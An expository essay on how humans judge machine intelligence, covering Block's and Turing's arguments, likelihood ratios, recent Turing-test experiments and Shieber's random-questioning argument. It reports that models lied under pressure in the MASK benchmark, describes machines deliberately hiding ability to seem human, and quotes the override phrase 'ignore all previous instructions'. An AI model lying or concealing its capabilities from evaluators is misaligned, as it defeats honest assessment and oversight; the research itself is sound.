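# How an AI could demonstrate its intelligence to humans, and what human judges can recognise

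## What a judge of machine intelligence has to decide

A judge of machine intelligence has to decide, from what an artificial system says or does, whether it thinks, how much it can do and whether its statements deserve trust. The modern discussion goes back to 1950, when the British mathematician Alan Turing set aside the question "Can machines think?" and proposed a game in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that until recently machines could not keep up a varied conversation, so the comparison with humans never became pressing. That changed with large language models, AI systems such as GPT and Claude that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*,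 a comment in *Nature*, that by reasonable standards such systems already have general intelligence. Critics reply that the models only recombine patterns from their training text.

Much of the difficulty in judging machine intelligence lies with the human judge, although most of the argument is about the machines. Even if a system is intelligent and trying to show it, the judge may be unable to follow its reasoning, or may mistake an unfamiliar style for stupidity. The judge may also have read so many fluent but empty answers that another fluent answer changes nothing. That reaction is reasonable, because an unintelligent imitation could have produced the same answer. The system therefore has to do something that an incapable system could not have done, and the judge has to be able to tell that this is the case.

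### Four claims

People who call an AI "intelligent" may be claiming any of several things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

One claim is that the system thinks at all. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), uses "intelligent" in this sense, to mean "something like the possession of thought or reason", rather than in the everyday sense in which one person is more intelligent than another. Block holds that whether a system thinks depends partly on how it produces its behaviour, so a machine that merely looked up its replies in a vast store of recorded conversations would not think, however sensible the replies.

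A spearate claim is about capability, meaning what a system can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it does it on the day of the test. Capability comes in degrees and varies from one kind of task to another, and a judge can measure a good deal of it without answering Block's question. The *Nature* comment treats evidence of capability as evidence of intelligence. As Johnson summarises it for the University of California, the comment arranges this evidence in tiers, from adequate conversation, through olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems, up to revolutionary discoveries, and holds that the best models have reached the middle tier. Someone who sides with Block can accept all the medals and still ask what sort of processing produced them. Chen and colleagues can answer that people credit one another with intelligence on just this kind of evidence. Since both sides already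 accept the medals, more of them will not end the disagreement.

A judge could also assess humanlikeness, or how closely a system's behaviour resembles a person's. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a version of Turing's game in which each judge chatted with a human and a machine for five minutes and then decided which was the human. Judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 in 73% of its games when its instructions described a persona, and in 36% when they did not, although both sets of instructions told it to convince the judge that it was human. The persona was a shy 19-year-old who used slang and had no "expansive world knowledge", so the model was far more convincing as a human when told to show less of what it knew. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game is "not a direct test of intelligence, but a test of humanlikeness". Their data support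 this, since a player's lack of knowledge was one of the most reliable reasons judges gave for their verdicts.

The last claim is that the system is honest, which means that it says what it takes to be true. Honesty differs from accuracy, because a system can be sincerely wrong or can lie about something it knows. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured the two separately. They asked a model about a fact in a situation that rewarded a false answer, such as writing a press statement, and then asked about the same fact several times in neutral terms to establish what it took to be true. They counted a lie when the model's statement under pressure contradicted its neutral answers. Across 27 models, accuracy tended to rise with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).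 The scores are now out of date, since the models are from 2025 or earlier, but they show that knowledge can grow without honesty growing too. A judge also has to settle whether a system is honest before relying on what it reports about itself to assess the other claims.

Passing tests of these four claims does not settle whether a system has experiences. Freire and colleagues note that crediting a system with competence does not imply that it feels anything. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, lists 37 indicators, only nine of which concern behaviour.

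### Two ways of getting it wrong

Block objects that Turing's game makes intelligence depend on the discernment of a human judge, and human judges make two kinds of mistake. They credit unintelligent machines with intelligence, and they fail to recognise it in intelligent ones.

Judges may give a false negative, rejecting a thinking machine because its answers have what Block calls a "machinish" style. Asking them whether each respondent is as intelligent as an average person, instead of which one is the machine, does not solve this, because prejudice against a machine-like style of thought would still affect their verdicts. Block imagines that humans trade with Martians for years, enjoy their films and publish in their journals, and then psychologists on both planets discover that Martian minds work by quite different mechanisms from human ones. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism"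 to conclude that the Martians had never been intelligent.

Turing considered the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a person does. He called the objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does in fact play the imitation game well. This reply works only for machines that pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives the example of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie. However capable it was, it would fail once the judge asked whether it was a machine, because it would not deny it.

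The opposite mistake is a false positive, which credits a system with a quality it lacks. Block's example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist. ELIZA looks for key words in order of rank. "Father" outranks "everybody", so "My father is afraid of everybody" gets a stock reply about fathers. The program does little more than this, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block observes that how easily such a program fools people depends on how suspicious they are and how much they know about machines, and he thinks it silly to make the nature of thought depend on that.

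Besides gullibility, false positives can come from outdated assumptions about how AI systems behave. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA in their 2025 experiment, and judges still took it for the human in 23% of its games. Many of these judges commented that they chose ELIZA because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI.

A judge who becomes stricter to avoid crediting machines with intelligence they lack will usually overlook more of the intelligence they have. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, think that researchers on language models have been too strict. Psychologists who study people know that a student can do well without real competence by cheating, or do badly despite having it because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers on language models apply this caution almost only to good results.

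### Being able and being disposed

The panicking student illustrates the difference between a disposition and a capacity to act intelligently, a distinction Block's paper relies on heavily. A disposition is roughly a list of conditionals of the form "if the system receives this input, it gives that output". A capacity is a similar list, but each conditional also requires the system to be in a certain internal state. In people these states include beliefs, desires and working limbs, while in a machine they may be as simple as having intact fuses.

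Someone paralysed by a drug loses the disposition to answer sensibly but keeps the capacity. Block also describes a machine that is intelligent but does not act intelligently, because it believes that doing so is not in its interest. This example probably seems more realistic now than it did in 1981. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a similar, more recent definition by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin. They hold that a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", but nobody can directly observe whether a system is trying.

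Often the missing condition is more mundane than motive. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether language models are sensitive to English grammar. In one method, they showed a model two numbered sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asked for the number of the better one. In the other, they compared the probabilities that the model assigned to each sentence. The second method often gave better results. Some models were therefore sensitive to grammar in ways the first method didn't reveal, because answering a question about grammar requires an additional skill.

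The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states as a general rule that a single success or failure does not settle whether a system has a capacity. That is correct, but a judge also needs to know how much each success or failure should count.

### How much a pass is worth

The standard measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) explains that the odds that a claim is true after a test equal the odds before the test multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

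How much a judge learns from a system passing a test depends on how often incapable systems pass it too. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 10% chance that a system can do some kind of work, and has a test that 90% of capable systems pass. Suppose also that 60% of incapable systems pass, by bluffing or by luck. Out of 1,000 systems like this one, 90 of the 100 capable systems pass, and so do 540 of the 900 incapable ones. Only 90 of the 630 systems that pass are capable, so a pass raises the probability from 10% to about 14%. If only 1% of incapable systems passed, there would be nine of them alongside the 90 capable ones, and a pass would raise the probability to about 91%.

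The capable systems did equally well in both cases, so all the difference came from the incapable ones. Even if every capable system passed the lax version, the figure would rise only to about 16%. A test's value therefore depends on how reliably incapable systems fail it. Kamitani and Shirakawa put this as "evidence lives in the denominator", where the denominator is the chance of a convincing result when the thing claimed is absent.

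The same arithmetic applies to failures, and it shows how the gap between capacity and disposition weakens them as evidence. The last row below assumes that capable systems seldom show what they can do, whether because of a bad format, too little time or a reason to hold back.

| Capable systems that pass | Incapable systems that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
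| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 91% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 20 | 69% | 8% |

The starting probability is 10% in every row. In the last row, a pass is still strong evidence, but a failure is almost no evidence because it only lowers the probability from 10% to 8%. So before concluding that a system *cannot* do something, a judge has to show that a capable system would have succeeded under the same conditions, which is usually harder to show.

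The starting 10% is a matter of opinion, and judges who start from different figures will end with different figures. They can still agree on the likelihood ratio if someone has measured how often incapable systems pass. An experimenter can measure this by giving the same test to systems known to lack the ability. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA in roughly this way to check that their judges could tell a weak machine from a person. GPT-4o, a large language model, passed for human in 21% of its games when playing without a persona, against ELIZA's 23%. Used as a measure of capability, this test of humanlikeness could not separate a modern language model from a few pages of keyword rules.

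A judge can make up for a weak test by repeating it only if the results are independent. Eleven independent passes, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise the judge's confidence from 10% to about 91%, as much as a single pass on the strict test would. But a system that has found one trick for one kind of question will keep passing by using it. Kamitani and Shirakawa warn that successes which all rest on the same shortcut are correlated, so further successes soon stop adding evidence.

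### Claim, rivals, test

The judge first has to decide which claim to test, because a test of humanlikeness provides little evidence about honesty, and a test of knowledge provides little evidence about whether anything is thinking. The judge then has to identify rival explanations, which are other ways the same performance could have been produced if the claim were false. Only then can the judge choose a test, which should be one where the claim and its rivals predict different results.

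Block tells a story, which a colleague assured him was true, that shows why the order matters. A man called Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. He plays black on one board and white on the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the opposite board, so that the grandmasters are playing each other. An observer who began with a test and asked for ten more games of the same kind would see more brilliant chess, but wouldn't learn whether Jones was a genius or a copyist, because both would produce the same moves. An observer who had first thought of copying would give Jones white on both boards, so that he had no white moves to copy and had to find his own.

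## Holding a conversation test

Unlike a fixed exam, a conversation lets the judge choose the questions, press on a weak answer and change the subject without warning. Turing's 1950 game is the best-known conversation test, and several research groups have run it with large language models. In some studies judges could not pick out the machine, while in others they nearly always could. Much of this disagreement probably comes from how each group set up the game.

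### Turing's game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) first describes a game for three people. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with a judge in another room, who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the judge by posing as a woman, while the woman tries to help the judge. Turing then supposes that a machine takes the man's part, and asks whether the judge will "decide wrongly as often" as before.

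*A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) follows the philosopher Jack Copeland's reading of the test, in which the machine passes if judges catch it no more often than they catch the man. If judges catch the man in 80% of games, a machine they also catch in 80% passes. Most modern experimenters use a simpler pass mark of 50%, the score a judge would get by guessing, so the same machine would fail their tests.

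Turing's paper also predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was a forecast about the machines of around 2000, not part of the criterion. People often mistake the figure for the pass mark. Turing set no time limit for the game itself. In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, he said he thought at least 100 years would pass before a machine succeeded. In the same discussion, he described a version in which a jury questions a single player, and said that the questioner should not be an expert on machines.

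### Early contestants

Weizenbaum did not write ELIZA to play Turing's game, and he objected when people treated it as a candidate for passing. The first regular contest was the Loebner Prize, which ran from 1991 to 2019 with conversations lasting 5 to 25 minutes. Its organisers gave a bronze medal to the best chatbot entered. Nobody won the silver medal and $25,000 offered for a program that fooled half the judges in a three-player game, or the gold medal and $100,000 offered for one that passed a harder test requiring a robot body.

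In 2014 the organisers of an event for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. They used Turing's prediction as a pass mark, so the chatbot needed to fool only 30% of the judges. Its programmers had also given it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made judges more patient with its limited conversation. Temtsin and colleagues see the same tactic in a later experiment, in which researchers told GPT-4 to be "kind of sassy", bad at maths and not very knowledgeable.

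### One witness or two

In the simplest version of the test, a judge talks to one witness, either a human or a machine, and says which it is. This version is easy to run on a large scale. More than 1.5 million people played "Human or Not?", an online game in which they chatted with a stranger for two minutes. According to a summary by Wellyanto and colleagues, players guessed correctly in 68% of games overall and in 60% of games with a bot.

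When a judge assesses a single witness, the verdict depends on how suspicious the judge is in general. A judge who trusts everyone will pass any machine, while an overly suspicious judge will fail real people, which is a common error. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, judges read extracts from Switchboard, a collection of transcribed American telephone calls, mixed with conversations written by language models. They attributed the openings of the real calls to humans only 29% of the time (14 of 49 verdicts), compared with 38% and 47% for two sets of openings by GPT-4. The figure for real calls rose to 64% with longer extracts, so the judges could recognise people when they had enough to read.

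In the single-witness version of the test, a machine that passes for human half the time may be well behind real people or ahead of them, depending on how often judges accept real people as human. In an earlier experiment of this kind, judges took GPT-4 for human in 49.7% of games under its best prompt, but took real people for human in 66%.

Turing's three-player version removes most of this difficulty. The judge knows that exactly one witness is human and has to choose, so general suspicion affects both equally. The judge can also compare the machine with a real person instead of an imagined one. The natural measure is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. This version had been much harder for machines, and in previous studies with older language models, judges correctly identified the machine in more than 90% of games.

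### Language models against people

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provides the best evidence that a machine can win. It is the published version of the 2025 experiment that the previous section drew on, and adds a study of longer games. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. Each participant played four rounds as the judge and four as the human witness.

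The judge saw two chat windows side by side, wrote the first message in each, and could not send a second until the witness had answered the first. No message could be longer than 300 characters. After five minutes at most, the judge said which witness they thought was human, how confident they were, and why. There were 1,023 games, and a typical conversation contained only eight messages.

The published paper also includes a study of fifteen-minute games, in which 205 new participants from Prolific played 396 games. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the study used GPT-5 instead. The table gives the win rates.

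| Machine witness | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
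| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Judges in both groups chose GPT-4.5 with its persona significantly more often than they chose the real person. GPT-5's 59% in the longer games only just met the usual statistical standard for being above chance, and judges chose Llama roughly as often as they chose people.

In these experiments, a machine passed if its win rate was not significantly below 50%. This is a weaker standard than it may seem, because a small experiment can easily fail to detect a real difference. Among the Prolific participants, even GPT-4.5 without a persona passed with a win rate of 42%, because it had played only 76 games. Careless judges would also help any machine to pass, since guessing produces a win rate of 50%.

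ELIZA, the deliberately weak machine, won far fewer games than that, so the judges were not simply guessing. But its losses don't show that the judges would have detected a moderately good imitation with visible faults. A stricter experiment could add several controls of increasing quality to find where the judges begin to fail.

### Telling the machine how to behave

Most of the models' success depended on the persona. Without it, they lost most of their games, even though they still had the rules, recent news and information that real participants would share, such as the pay or the current psychology courses. GPT-4.5 without the persona did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

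Jones and Bergen do not think that this undermines the result. They point out that every program needs instructions, and that a human wrote ELIZA's too. They add that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. Both replies are fair if the question is whether a language model can imitate a person, but they are less help to a judge who wants to learn about capability. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and abilities in both conditions, yet its win rate doubled.

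The human witnesses had no coaching. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if given the same character to play. Some passages in Turing's text suggest that the machine and the man should both pretend to be women. That contest would be fairer because both witnesses would be acting, and the judge's task would be harder.

### What judges ask

Turing imagined a judge asking about poetry, chess and arithmetic. The judges in San Diego and on Prolific made small talk in 61% of games. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half the games, and asked the witness whether it was human in 19%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, even counting questions about current events.

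The judges' reasons most often concerned linguistic style (27%), such as a typing error or "more 'humanly' language". Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, such as a witness who kept avoiding questions. Many judges reported only a feeling that they could "just tell".

The most popular questions worked less well than some tactics that judges rarely tried. Judges did poorly when they asked about the weather or human experiences, because models trained on a great deal of human writing about such things. They did best when they hit random keys, typed nonsense, or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" that aims to make a model abandon its instructions. Because few judges tried these tactics, Jones and Bergen cannot say whether the tactics expose machines or whether judges who were already good at the game happened to use them.

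Besides a witness's lack of knowledge, accurate judges tended to cite how it handled questions, for instance that it always asked a question back.

These habits limit what the experiments can show about intelligence. In nearly nine games out of ten, the judge never tested the machine's knowledge or reasoning, so a model with much less of either might have won just as often.

### Removing the time limit

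Temtsin and colleagues object that nobody has followed Turing's instructions, mainly because everyone has imposed a time limit. They ran each of his two games 37 times at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and let the judges take as long as they liked. Participants sat in separate rooms, practised first with a dummy chatbot, and played only once. The experimenters kept people from computer science and philosophy out of the machine game, following Turing's remark about experts.

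Judges correctly identified the machine, GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games. They were right in only 16 of the 37 games between a man and a woman. The machine failed badly by Turing's own comparison, because it fooled judges far less often than the men did.

The Canterbury group suggest that machines may have passed elsewhere because the games were short. Their own judges took about fourteen minutes on average, rather than five, but the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right. The fifteen-minute games are also evidence against this explanation, because GPT-5 and Llama still passed in games slightly longer than the Canterbury average. Extra time may still help judges a little. Among Prolific participants, Llama's win rate fell from 65% at five minutes to 56% at fifteen, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%, although either drop could be due to chance.

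Other differences between the experiments seem at least as important. GPT-4-Turbo is older than any of the language models in the American games. Its instructions were to answer "in formal language" and in no more than two sentences, nearly the opposite of the slangy persona that did so well. They also included making frequent grammatical mistakes, but mistakes in formal prose may not look much like a student typing.

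The judges probably differed too. Those in the five-minute games quite often took ELIZA for the human, whereas the Canterbury judges made a single mistake in 37 games against a much better machine. A person who has come to a university room to play one game is likely to pay more attention than someone playing eight rounds online. The Canterbury participants also all belonged to the same university, which may have helped. In the American experiment, students were harder to fool than Prolific participants for every machine in the table, and Jones and Bergen suggest that it helped to be able to ask fellow students about campus slang and places to have lunch.

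No experiment has separated these explanations. Doing so would require testing the same model and prompt in both settings. Until then, the Canterbury result is good evidence that attentive judges can identify an older model with a stiff manner, but much weaker evidence about a current model with a good prompt.

### A test in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a machine to have difficulty passing as human in Finland. There is far less Finnish than English text to train on, and everyday spoken Finnish is very different from the written language. In previous imitation games, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country found it hard to pass as majority Finns. The researchers preregistered the prediction that judges would identify the model more often than chance.

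The test ran online in May 2026 with ChatGPT 5.2 and no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The judge asked a question, saw the human's and the machine's answers together, and gave a provisional verdict, repeating this at least three times before giving a final verdict. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, so the model passed, contrary to the prediction.

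The result should be treated with some caution because it comes from only 36 games. Excluding undecided judges, it is compatible with a true accuracy of about 35% to 67%. The experiment also had no weak machine as a control, and the experimenters told the model how long the human's answer was so that it could match the length. But the games were long and had no deadline, so lack of time cannot explain the judges' poor accuracy.

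In their written reasons, sixteen judges mentioned colloquial language as a sign of a human, across 23 exchanges. They were right in 2 of these, undecided in 6 and wrong in 15, usually because the machine had written the colloquial answer. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give to their ten-year-old selves. One witness recommended buying Bitcoin at 18, while the other said that not everything was "gonna" work out. The judge chose the second as human because of that word and a missing comma. Segersven and Henttonen use the exchange to show how colloquial language misleads judges.

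The judges had good reason to rely on language. It has usually been the best way to catch people imitating another group, because outsiders get the local way of talking slightly wrong. But the machine they were judging writes colloquial Finnish well. They did better when they looked for signs of a personal history, and perhaps when they looked for known weaknesses of language models, although they tried this in only 24 exchanges. In an earlier test among rock climbers, a model was fluent in climbing slang and facts but unconvincing about fear and the discipline of training.

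These findings weaken an argument in favour of the American results. Jones and Bergen concede that the persona might look like a trick, but they reply that tricks alone cannot win a three-player game, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the other window. This assumes that judges weigh everything the two witnesses write. A machine can win with slang and punctuation if the judge decides on those alone. Style was also the most common reason judges gave in the American games, though at 27% it can hardly account for all of GPT-4.5's success.

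The Finnish experiment also qualifies another of their conclusions, that models cannot easily work out for themselves which behaviour will seem human. The researchers described the experiment to the model, asked it to write a prompt setting out the persona, and used what it wrote. A model that does badly when merely told to seem human may therefore do well if someone first asks it to plan how.

### Whether the difference is in the text

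When a judge cannot tell two witnesses apart, their messages may be alike, or they may differ in ways the judge has missed. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these possibilities. They collected answers from people and GPT models to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding, and showed pairs of answers to more than 3,800 human judges. They also trained a simple statistical classifier on features such as length, typing errors and punctuation.

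The classifier distinguished GPT-4's answers from human ones with 98% accuracy, and GPT-5's with 92.5%. GPT-5's writing was therefore somewhat closer to human writing, but clear differences remained. People became much worse at noticing them. On a scale where zero means guessing, human judges trying to identify the human answer scored 1.10 against GPT-4 and only 0.27 against GPT-5. When GPT-5 was the judge, it scored about 2 at detecting its own answers.

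These were single answers to set stories, and a conversation might leave fewer traces. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) therefore gave transcripts of 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games to GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It picked out the human in 89% of the pairs, compared with 55% for the people who had judged those games.

The persona deceived both human and language-model judges, reducing the humans' accuracy from 69% to 40% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 96% to 59%. It made little difference to GPTZero, which relies on how predictable the wording is rather than on the witness's apparent character. But GPTZero was right in only 59% of ELIZA's games, because ELIZA's canned replies do not resemble a language model's output. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 judged every ELIZA game correctly.

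The comparison between automatic detectors and human judges is not quite fair. The detectors read finished transcripts, while the human judges had to think of questions and hold two conversations within a time limit. Some of the best detectors are also newer than the machines being tested and may have been trained on those machines' writing. Even so, the transcripts contained enough information to identify most of the machines.

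A pass therefore shows only that these judges could not tell the machine from a person in this setting. Someone else might have been able to, and the machine's messages may still have differed from a person's. Jones and Bergen add that judges compare each witness with their own ideas of how people and machines behave. This is how GPT-4.5 could seem more human than actual humans, and why the same machine may start to fail once people's ideas change.

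Passing the test is even weaker evidence of thought. This would be true even without Block's objection that a machine could pass by looking up stored replies, or the cognitive scientist Robert French's objection that the test detects only human intelligence. Passing does show that a machine can stand in for a stranger in a short chat without the other person noticing, which matters in practice because fraudsters could exploit it.

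### Voices, friends and colours

Changing the medium can reverse the result. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine spoken-conversation systems, including versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Volunteers recorded short dialogues with the systems, and 397 people listened to recordings and judged whether one of the speakers was human. They took the machines for human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system. They recognised real people as human in 87% of the English recordings and 70% of the Chinese ones.

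Listeners could not ask questions, which made the test easier for the machines in one respect, and the researchers had removed recordings in which a system said it was a machine. The systems still failed, mainly because of how they sounded. Their rhythm and stress were too regular, and they rarely hesitated or breathed audibly. Separate ratings put them near human level for logical coherence and for remembering what had been said, which the test result alone would not show. The systems date from 2025, and newer voices may do better.

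This study also suggests that judges may be able to learn. Listeners most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. In the American text games, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made a consistent difference. Experience may help only if the machine has a fault that people can learn to notice, such as an artificial-sounding voice.

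The test can also be made harder by asking the machine to imitate a particular person. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages and tested it on 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues. When the system and a friend both pretended to be the researcher, judges chose the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When the system competed with the real researcher, judges chose the researcher in 13 of 20. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance. The rules also forbade questions such as what the judge had given the researcher for a birthday, which would have settled many rounds immediately. That restriction was sensible for studying style and personality, but a judge in real life should ask such questions.

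A machine can resemble people in more than conversation. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap between humans and AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared 636 people with 37 AI systems on three language tasks and three vision tasks: captioning images, associating words, holding a conversation, estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting where attention will go in an image. Across 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges, they found that the gap was narrowing. Some of these tasks clearly show the difference between humanlikeness and capability. For example, there is no right or wrong answer to which word "table" brings to mind, so a system's answer can only be more or less like a person's.

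### Why a capable machine has to hold back

Turing considers the objection that a judge could expose any machine by setting it arithmetic, because its answers would be too accurate. He replies that a machine built for the game would make deliberate mistakes. His paper also includes a sample exchange in which the judge asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player pauses for about thirty seconds and then answers 105,621, which is 100 too low.

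Modern experimenters make similar arrangements. Jones and Bergen delayed each of the language models' messages according to its length and the length of the message before it, since no person reads and types a paragraph in a second. The persona's ignorance in their 2025 preprint served the same purpose. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote an even more explicit prompt for the Finnish test. In translation, the stated aim is "not to appear intelligent or helpful" but to seem like a credible ordinary person. The player may forget details and answer evasively, and is warned against understanding everything "too quickly and perfectly".

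A machine needs to hold back because the judge is trying to tell it apart from an ordinary person, and any ability that ordinary people lack helps the judge identify it. Suppose the judge asks both witnesses to translate a paragraph into Finnish, Swahili and Korean. One apologises and the other produces three good translations in four seconds. The translations are far more likely to come from a machine, so a sensible judge will decide that the witness who apologised is the human.

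More ability helps a machine pass until it reaches the level of an ordinary person, because it makes fewer mistakes that a person would not make. Beyond that level, more ability counts against the machine unless it hides it. Hiding it well takes some skill, since the machine has to anticipate what the judge expects a person to know and how quickly a person would reply. A judge might reasonably give it credit for that skill, but could not detect it from the conversation. If the judge asked for translations, a system that could do them but pretended otherwise would give the same apology as a system that could not.

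## Ruling out memorised answers

A system that gives a judge a run of sensible answers may have worked nothing out and simply repeated replies that somebody had stored in it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, raised this objection to Turing's game in 1956. In a passage quoted by the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), they imagine a machine with a reply to every possible input, fixed in advance. Such a machine would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but would not fit the usual idea of it.

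### A reply for every conversation

Block's detailed version of the idea starts with every string of sentences that people could type in an hour. The number of strings is enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed. A large team of programmers goes through them and keeps those that read as conversations in which one party always responds sensibly. To give that party a consistent character, the programmers write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would have said.

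The machine then only has to look up its replies. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one and types the next line. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on for the rest of the hour.

This machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge might say. Block still says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares the machine to a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies that someone else thought up. Unlike the person speaking over the radio, the programmers finished their thinking before the conversation began and never hear the questions.

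The example shows that behaviour does not logically entail intelligence. Two systems could answer every possible question equally well even if only one of them was thinking. Block considers the objection that the machine would be too big. He estimates that an hour's test would involve roughly 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, so one conceivable counterexample is enough. He adds that the machine might even be physically possible if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible.

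That leaves open what a judge most needs to know, which is whether a real machine could be working this way.

### Proof by random questions

Shieber accepts that Block is right in principle, but argues that a conversation can rule out stored answers with so little chance of error that the remaining doubt makes no practical difference. He takes the idea from interactive proofs, which the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power asks random questions to become almost certain of a claim made by a more powerful prover it does not trust.

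Suppose the prover claims that two huge networks of points and lines have different structures, and the verifier cannot compare them unaided. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one network, redraws it with the points shuffled, and asks the prover which network it came from. If the structures differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the drawing could have come from either, and the prover can only guess. A prover making a false claim passes one round half the time, but passes 20 rounds in a row only about once in a million attempts.

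Shieber offers this as an analogy for the Turing test and does not claim that a conversation is literally such a proof. Both rely on inferring from a random sample to everything outside it. He imagines throwing darts at random at a black board with one red region. If 75 out of 100 darts land in the red, the region very probably covers more than half the board. In the same way, a judge who asks random questions can infer how a system would have answered other questions.

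To put a number on this, the judge needs two thresholds. The first, tl, is the share of all possible questions that a system must be able to answer sensibly before the judge credits it with a general capacity. The second, ts, is a higher pass mark for the sample. The judge then draws k questions at random. A false positive is a system that beats ts on the sample although its true share is below tl. Shieber derives an upper limit on the probability of this:

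e^(−ck), where c = (tl − ts)² / (2(1 − tl))

If tl is 1/2 and ts is 3/4, then (tl − ts)² is 1/16 and 2(1 − tl) is 1, so c is 1/16. The table gives the resulting limits and those for a stricter standard.

| Questions asked | tl = 1/2, ts = 3/4 | tl = 0.8, ts = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2 × 10^−3 | 8 × 10^−2 |
| 300 | 7 × 10^−9 | 6 × 10^−4 |
| 1,000 | 7 × 10^−28 | 1 × 10^−11 |

The stricter standard takes more questions, but the limit falls exponentially in both columns. A similar calculation covers false negatives, provided capable systems would do comfortably better than ts.

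Shieber's formula gives a false positive rate of about 1 in 140 million for 300 questions, not the 1 in 10^10 he states in both the full paper, published in *Noûs*, and a shorter version, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* (2006). Reaching 1 in 10^10 takes around 370 questions. He also says that, at his stated rate, a test of all humanity would be expected to produce no false positives, but the rate from his formula would allow nearly 60 among eight billion people. The mistake does not damage his argument, because the formula gives an upper limit far above the actual probability. For a system that can answer exactly half of all questions, calculating the probability directly gives less than 1 in 10^17.

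### How long a memory could last

Random sampling exposes a system that got lucky, but Block's machine can answer every question, so Shieber excludes it with a further argument, based on storage.

A system needs little space to store answers to the questions a judge actually asks. But if the sample shows that it can answer half of *all* possible questions, and it answers from memory, it must have stored answers to that entire half. The number of answers it must store grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible texts.

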